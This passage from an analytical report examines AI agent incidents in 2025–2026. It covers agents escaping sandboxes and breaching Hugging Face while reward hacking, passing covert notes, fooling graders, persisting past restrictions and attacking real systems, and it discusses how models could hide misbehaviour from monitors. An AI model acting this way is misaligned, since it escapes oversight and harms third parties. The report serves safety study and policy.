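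The most obvious alternative explanation is that people used agents more, since agents can delete someone's files and chatbots cannot. If the people who post on X used agents about three times as much in March as in October, the incidents could have grown this much without any change in how agents behaved per task. The comparison with posts does not rule this out, because many of those posts are about ordinary chatbots. Growing use would still be a concern, because the total danger grows with exposure.

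New products could also have contributed. Several companies released more capable agents during those months, and OpenClaw, a free framework for running agents, appeared in November. Early users of a new product are probably more likely to test its limits and post the results. A rise could also come from one product's careless design rather than from a general change in AI models.

Publicity could have encouraged more people to post. The matplotlib and email cases both happened in the last month of the study. Merging the 112 posts about the emails removed the repeated accounts, but it did not remove posts by people the story prompted to share their own experiences. Eastern Eye (2026) reports that software developers posted most of the cases recorded in 2026, and news of this kind spreads quickly among them.

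The cut-off at 5 makes the count sensitive to how well people document what they saw. Claude had instructions to score a post zero if it had no transcript, and to rank a well-documented minor incident above a dramatic claim without evidence. If users learned to attach clearer screenshots, some posts would have moved from 4 to 5 even if the agents behaved as before. About three quarters of the incidents scored exactly 5, so a small shift in scores could change the count a lot. A cut-off of 6 would have counted 182 incidents instead of 698. Repeating the comparison at 6 and at 7 would show whether the rise depends on the cut-off. The 30 incidents that scored 7 or more would be enough to detect a tripling, but not a doubling.

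Mistakes by the classifier are a less likely explanation. On a sample of 52 posts, Claude's scores agreed slightly more with the consensus of two human experts (0.77) than the experts' scores did with each other (0.70). But 52 posts are too few to show how often Claude wrongly accepts an ordinary post. By the rule of three, even if Claude had made no mistakes on the sample, its error rate could be almost 6%, while only about 0.5% of posts scored 5 or more.

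A constant error rate would mean that the true rise was larger than the recorded one. If Claude wrongly turned 1 post in 1,000 into a separate incident, about 31 of the 65 incidents in the first month and 53 of the 319 in the last would be false. Genuine incidents would then have grown from 34 to 266, or nearly eightfold. Errors could have created the rise only if the error rate had increased over time.

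The study gives good evidence that people posted many more well-documented cases, but weak evidence that agents became more likely to scheme. To tell the two apart, researchers would need the number of agent runs, which companies have and the public does not. An easier test would be to recruit a fixed group of developers and automatically log the number of tasks and every instruction their agents disobeyed.

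### The count for July 2026

The Centre has continued the count as the Loss of Control Observatory. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high as researchers warn of growing risks* (2026), which draws on findings the observatory shared with the Guardian, reports more than 300 incidents in July, almost double the number in June. Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026) gives the exact figures as 306 and 158. Daily averages make it easier to compare these with the original study:

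| Period | Incidents | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| October 12 to November 12, 2025 | 65 | 2.0 |
| February 9 to March 12, 2026 | 319 | 10.0 |
| June 2026 | 158 | 5.3 |
| July 2026 | 306 | 9.9 |

If the observatory kept the same method, the rate in July only returned to its level in February and March. The doubling looks dramatic because June was low. The record in the headlines seems to refer to the 30 days to August 7, for which DoNews' *英国AI失控事件激增* (2026) gives an average of 11.3 incidents a day, about 13% above the rate in February and March. Under the Poisson model, the later of two equally dangerous periods would exceed the earlier by at least that much about one time in 17. Such a difference is even more likely when the later period is picked for having the highest rate on record.

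The fall before July is harder to reconcile with steady growth in scheming. Agents may have improved in the spring and then worsened again with new releases, or public interest may have faded after the February cases and returned in the summer. A monthly count cannot distinguish these explanations.

### Extending the counts to 2030

A forecast of incident counts depends heavily on the assumed form of growth. The yearly totals from the AI Index can give very different answers for 2030:

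| Assumption | Incidents in 2030 |
|---|---|
| The total grows by the same number each year (about 107) | About 900 |
| The total grows by the same percentage each year (about 56%) | About 3,300 |
| The same percentage method, after adding 37 late entries to 2025 | About 4,700 |

Three yearly totals are too few to show which form of growth is right. The percentage method is also sensitive to late reports. In the last row, raising one year's total by a tenth raises the forecast by about 40%, because the correction increases both the starting point and the growth rate.

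All three forecasts assume that the database will keep recording the same share of incidents. From May to July 2026, its editors added entries at a rate of about 590 a year. They would have to work more than five times as fast, or hand much of the job to software, to record 3,300 incidents from 2030 within a year. Any forecast of the count therefore depends partly on the editors' capacity. It is even less informative about catastrophes, because fraud could account for most of the growth.

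The X data allow a quick test of the percentage method. The observatory found 306 incidents in July, but it would have found about 2,000 if the number had kept growing as it did between October and March.

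## Misbehaviour of AI agents in tests and internal use

Posts on X show only what users notice and decide to share. AI companies and government testers have much better records, because they can log every action an agent takes and count its runs. Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) searched such logs and published cases in which agents had acted against real organisations without permission. The most serious cases happened during tests of hacking ability, for which the testers had switched off some safeguards.

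### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a software vulnerability. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The agents were supposed to have no internet access, but some got out. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have the test answers, and broke into its live systems between July 11 and 13. The research model did most of this. OpenAI classes the behaviour as reward hacking, which means getting a good score in a way the designers did not intend.

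The agents copied four private code repositories and gained administrator-level control of a cluster of machines. They also reached five customer datasets, but Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in any software it shipped (Dubach, 2026, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*). Hugging Face caught and contained the attack itself. It announced the breach without knowing who was behind it, and five days later OpenAI said its models were responsible (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*).

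OpenAI's timeline shows how much had already happened:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| May 8 | An agent with an impossible task tries to reach the internet and fails |
| May 12–13 | Agents start leaving notes for one another in an internal software service |
| May 26 | Agents get internet access they should not have; others use strangers' credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face |
| June 26 | Agents gain administrator access to the internal service |
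| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alarm, and staff decide the test can continue |
| July 5 | A second alarm follows an outage; staff take the service offline and start closing the routes the agents had used |
| July 7 | Hacking tests resume |
| July 8–9 | Agents find another way out |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |

By May 26, 46 days before the July breach, agents had passed notes, reached the internet and used other people's credentials on Hugging Face. OpenAI found no evidence that the May repository was connected to the breach. Like the 1977 event at Davis-Besse, the May incident was a precursor in the sense that it was a separate event that followed much the same sequence as the later one.

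OpenAI reviewed millions of agent runs after it knew what to look for, so the sequence looks clearer in hindsight than it was at the time. The response to the June 27 alarm is harder to excuse, because staff traced the alarm at the time to agents that were using an improvised message board and moving through the network, but still let the test run. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the importance of the message board even after the July 5 alarm, and it accepts that some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

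The near misses in this case probably raised the hazard, unlike a stuck valve, which does not make other valves more likely to stick. OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when the message board and the internet access were available, and some training tasks rewarded agents that succeeded by probing systems they were not supposed to touch. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs and found that this probing had become more common. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed about the same, so monitoring only the total would have missed a sharp rise in the more serious kind, such as passing data to another agent.

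The number of runs is also a poor measure of exposure, because the same model would probably misbehave more in a test with more impossible tasks. The 898 tasks include 198 that no model has ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

### Scoring the breach like a reactor fault

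To estimate the conditional probability of catastrophe as the NRC does, an analyst first has to choose the disaster. Reactors have an obvious one in core damage. For Hugging Face, a reasonable choice is that harmful code spreads to the many organisations that download models and software from the site. As with reactors, safeguards that failed get a probability of 1:

| Safeguard | What happened | Chance of failure to use |
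|---|---|---|
| Filters, cautionary instructions and review of risky actions | OpenAI had switched them off or left them out for the test | 1 |
| Isolation from the internet | Failed | 1 |
| Staff response to the two alarms | Did not prevent the breach | 1 |
| Hugging Face's access controls | Failed | 1 |
| Hugging Face's detection and containment | Worked | Unknown |
| The agents' narrow aim | They looked for test answers and did not spread harmful code | Unknown |
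| Checks by organisations that download from the site | Not needed | Unknown |

There is a little evidence about detection. Two of the three victims, both organisations that Claude models broke into during Anthropic's tests, had not noticed the intrusion. A failure rate of two in three is very crude, because there are only three cases and the attacks differed in size. There is hardly any evidence about the other two unknowns. The agents' narrow aim was not fully reliable, since one agent planted an altered file in OpenAI's own systems so that a test machine would run it, although OpenAI found no evidence that any machine did.

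If each of those two safeguards fails between 1% and 50% of the time, the score lies between 1 in 15,000 and 1 in 6. The lower figure would be a routine precursor on the NRC's scale, while the higher one would be about 28 times the score of the damaged reactor lid at Davis-Besse. This range is too wide to show how close the breach came to a catastrophe, but the method does identify the failure rates that need to be measured. Companies could measure how often intrusions go unnoticed by staging harmless ones.

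Multiplying the chances also assumes that the safeguards fail independently. At OpenAI, one internal service gave the agents both a place to exchange messages and a way out, so one weakness undermined several controls. An event tree drawn in April would probably have had no branch for this weakness. OpenAI calls the breach the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation, and attributes it to a combination of unexpected cooperation, unknown software flaws and indirect network routes. This combination is close to Perrow's description of a system accident, except that many of its parts had already appeared together in May and June.

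### Nineteen actions in 122 runs

On July 28, a week after OpenAI's announcement, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. AISI was running a hacking challenge with seven models and had deliberately given them internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions against real people and organisations that went beyond the task. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several online identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert and found no resulting harm.

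| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The runs were not independent. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and reused accounts and files that an earlier one had left in public. The ten affected runs may therefore amount to only a few separate events, too few to compare the two leading models reliably. If the runs had been independent and the two models equally prone to such actions, GPT-5.6 Sol would have had so few of the affected runs only about 2% of the time. The other five models had no affected runs, but this is weak evidence too, because by the rule of three, 44 runs without an event are consistent with a rate of almost 7%.

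The attack on the software project is a good candidate for a precursor because one more failure, approval by a less careful maintainer, could have put malicious code into software that real people use. AISI writes that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. In some runs, faulty instructions made the task look impossible to solve legitimately, which probably encouraged the behaviour, but agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions.

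AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Non-stationarity causes this kind of error. In this case, the long record of uneventful tests came from models that AISI was no longer testing.

### What Anthropic found in its logs

OpenAI's announcement also led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three incidents, involving six of the 141,006 test runs the company checked. The test instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open, and Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations. In one incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems within about an hour.

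In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in a batch of transcripts that the first search had missed. Anthropic says it then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial scan flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

Six runs in 141,006 transcripts is a rate of about 1 in 23,500, while seven runs in 481 million is about 1 in 69 million. Estimating how often Claude attacks real systems when it has the opportunity requires dividing instead by the number of hacking tests in which the internet was open by mistake, which was probably far smaller than either transcript count.

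In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) added milder cases. Claude had run commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions on data. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal.

On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. It had been instructed to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the website's records had marked the tip as spam and that nobody forwarded it to the police. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later. Delays like this make incident counts for the most recent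 months too low, as also happens in databases built on news stories.

A false tip could waste detectives' time, but it is not a step towards catastrophe. It should therefore count for little as a warning, just as cut fingers do for refinery explosions. But the common cause hypothesis has a stronger case here than in a refinery, because the same model can fill in forms one day and attack servers the next, with the same bad habits. Anthropic calls most of the October cases "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. OpenAI and AISI also list persistence among the causes of their much more serious events.

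Some results support this link. Mythos 5, which was responsible for 17 of AISI's 19 actions, also did unusually badly in Anthropic's tests for recklessness and biased reasoning. But Anthropic chose those tests after it studied the incidents. The evidence would be stronger if a minor habit, measured before release, predicted which models later did something serious.

The incidents also show how quickly a database entry can go out of date. In July, Anthropic described them as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because Claude had repeatedly said it was in a simulation. By September, the company had changed its view. Tests on edited versions of the transcripts showed that Mythos 5 usually continued the attack even when there was clearer evidence that it was on the real internet, and stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks it should not have relied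 so heavily on Claude's stated beliefs.

### Tens of thousands of incidents

In late September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of incidents in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The figure came from unnamed sources. It sounds alarming, but even a low rate gives a large total when companies run so many tests:

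| Share of runs with an incident | 200,000 runs | 500,000 runs | 1 million runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 1.5% | 3,000 | 7,500 | 15,000 |
| 5% | 10,000 | 25,000 | 50,000 |

Mills makes the same point, noting that companies conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. The total cannot be converted into a rate because it combines at least two companies, successful and unsuccessful attempts, and events from both internal tests and the real world. Some of the tests deliberately tried to make models misbehave. The total will also grow as investigators read more old transcripts, even if models have stopped misbehaving.

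The 1.5% row uses a real figure from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the company's published report on the model's tests. The model tried to escape its sandbox, a sealed test environment, in 1.5% of runs in adversarial experiments where it could not solve the task without escaping. The figure alone therefore doesn't show how often the model would try to escape in ordinary use.

The two rates might be very different. If users give a model 10 million tasks a day, 1 in 1,000 of those tasks is impossible to complete inside the sandbox, and the model tries to escape in 1.5% of the impossible ones, it makes 150 attempts a day, or 0.0015% of all tasks. Safeguards could lower this further. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the instructions and software that surround its released models cut their tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. The same reduction here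 would leave one or two attempts a day.

The true rate could also be higher than calculated here, for instance if a model behaves better when a task looks like a test. The 1.5% figure is still useful for comparing successive versions of a model, as long as the tasks stay the same.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

A better estimate would let a company predict before release what a model will do across billions of requests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Erik Jones, Meg Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method based on extreme value models like those traffic engineers use to predict crashes.

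An ordinary test records only whether the model misbehaved. Jones, Tong and colleagues estimate the probability that each request will produce the bad behaviour, even if that probability is tiny. They then look at the riskiest requests in the sample. As a sample grows, it is more likely to include a very risky request, and they found that the highest probability rises in a regular way. If *p* is the probability for the riskiest of *n* requests, then approximately

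−ln(p) = c × n^(−b)

where *c* and *b* are constants that the researchers estimate from the test.

In an invented example, the riskiest of 100 requests has a 1 in 1 million chance of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The number of zeros has fallen by a third, from six to four, and the formula assumes that it will fall by another third with each tenfold increase:

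| Requests | Chance for the riskiest request |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | About 1 in 15 |

Someone who sent each of the first 1,000 requests once would almost certainly see no misbehaviour. According to the forecast, however, a million requests are likely to include at least one that is quite dangerous. Jones, Tong and colleagues report that they could forecast the emergence of several kinds of bad behaviour, including power-seeking actions and help with making dangerous chemicals, for up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested.

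A thousandfold forecast is impressive compared with eight hours of traffic footage, but a test of 1,000 requests would still reach only a million. The forecast also assumes that later requests resemble those in the test. This is reasonable for a chatbot whose users keep asking similar questions, but much less so for the Hugging Face breach, where agents influenced one another and found routes that no tester had planned. The method would also miss a model that behaves well only in tests, since all its probabilities come from the test.

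### Will smaller failures come first?

People who study AI risk have long disagreed about whether smaller failures will give warning of an AI catastrophe. Those who expect a warning argue that models improve in steps, so a model with a dangerous tendency but limited ability will act on it and fail or get caught, revealing the tendency before any model can do enormous harm with it.

The events of 2026 fit this expectation well. Agents attacked real systems, the damage was limited, and people found out about the attacks. The models were also fairly open about what they did. OpenAI found that its agents wrote explicitly in their reasoning about attempts to fool the test's automated graders, and Anthropic found no sign that Claude had tried to hide its actions in the four break-ins. The failures also led OpenAI to pause training of its most capable models in September until it had better safeguards,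 Mills reports.

The opposing argument is that the most dangerous model would leave no record of misbehaviour. A model that could hide its misbehaviour would have reason to behave well in every test and misbehave only when it seemed almost certain that nobody was watching. It could wait for such a chance because a released model handles far more tasks than its testers set.

Nobody has shown that any of the 2026 models did this, but the events show how a record could contain no sign of misbehaviour that had occurred. Anthropic's checks before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. When Anthropic tried a new monitor on the old transcripts, the monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. Mythos 5 was also more likely to say that its actions might have done harm when it was told that no outside observer would see the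 answer.

Those who expect a warning can reply that models will have to get good at hiding, and that early attempts will fail. How long the warning lasts then depends on how reliably a model hides and how often it tries. If it hides each attempt successfully with probability *h*, independently of the others, its chance of a clean record after *n* attempts is *h*ⁿ:

| Chance of hiding each attempt | Clean record after 5 attempts | Clean record after 50 attempts |
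|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 95% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 95% |

A model that successfully hides 90% of its attempts at misbehaviour will almost certainly be caught if it tries 50 times. A more cautious model with the same success rate that tries only five times has a better than even chance of escaping notice. A model ten times less likely to be caught on each attempt has a good chance of escaping notice even after 50 attempts. If companies replace models every few months, the period in which models hide misbehaviour badly enough to be caught could be short.

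Companies respond to bad behaviour by training against it, which may remove the warning sign without removing the cause. In a 2025 study, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model whenever its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat on programming tasks. The model often went on cheating but learned to leave the intention out of its reasoning, so a monitor that read the reasoning would have recorded an improvement.

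Anthropic has some evidence that its own training does more than this. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. More alignment training also reduced biased reasoning on a test that Anthropic had kept out of training. But in the simulation, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the result doesn't show what they would do if they believed the targets were real.

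The two sides may be right about different dangers. In a 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by one of its models, Anthropic argued that its evidence gave strong reassurance about harms that would need long, reliable and undetected effort, but less reassurance about harms that a single action could cause. A model that has to hide for months before it can do great damage has many chances to make a mistake, but there may be no earlier failures to observe if it needs only one opportunity.

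So far, the evidence from existing models favours the people who expected visible failures. It is weaker support for a forecast, because those models hid their misbehaviour poorly or did not try to hide it. Visible failures are also of little use if nobody acts on them. Warning signs from OpenAI's agents appeared more than two months before the breach and included an alarm that staff investigated, but the breach still happened.

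### What companies must report

The public learned of these events because companies, a breached firm and a government tester chose to disclose them. Three sets of rules require developers of the most capable models to report some incidents to the authorities:

| Rules | What counts | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from a loss of control or from stolen or altered model weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; some kinds of deception by a model against its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
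| New York's RAISE Act | After amendments, largely the same as California | 72 hours | Due to take effect on January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets limits of 2 to 15 days | Has applied since August 2025 |

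(Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.)

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that Californian officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's threshold. This fits the wording of SB 53, since most of its definition covers only incidents in which someone is hurt, and nobody was. The law describes a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage in a single incident, and the breach caused nothing on that scale.

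The clause on deception comes closest. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents did try to fool automated graders, though the company found little evidence that they tried to fool human reviewers. A regulator could argue about whether that is enough. This makes the rule a poor way to collect precursors, because the company must judge the catastrophic risk before anyone else has seen the evidence.

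OpenAI notified the EU authorities. GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, points out that the EU rules do not require an independent investigation or require developers to routinely share lessons with one another. OpenAI and Anthropic both voluntarily brought in METR, an independent evaluation group.

GovAI recommends that reporting laws cover near misses, along with incidents during training, testing and internal use. The 2026 events strongly support both changes. The Hugging Face breach, the attack on the software project and the four Claude break-ins all came from tests, and each did little measurable harm. SB 53 already requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but these contain a company's opinion of its risk rather than an account of what a model did, as an incident report would. The NRC's precursor program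 could not work without compulsory reports of events that hurt nobody.

The main practical difficulty is that tens of thousands of reports could bury the important ones, as happened before Three Mile Island. A near miss therefore needs a narrow definition. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes a proposed industry scheme that offers one. Members would report cases in which an AI system accesses or exploits someone else's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorised. The use of strangers' credentials on Hugging Face on May 26, more than six weeks before the break-in, would probably have been reportable by that standard, but OpenAI would first have had to notice it.

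Compulsory reporting could discourage companies from looking for incidents. Anthropic found its incidents because it searched for them, and a company that never searches its logs has nothing to report. GovAI proposes trialling legal protection for companies that report early and candidly, similar to the limited immunity American pilots receive for reporting their own mistakes. It also wants rules on which data developers must preserve. Those rules could cover the number of runs, the type of task and which safeguards were switched on, so that a regulator could calculate an incident rate for each model and compare it with the previous model's rate.
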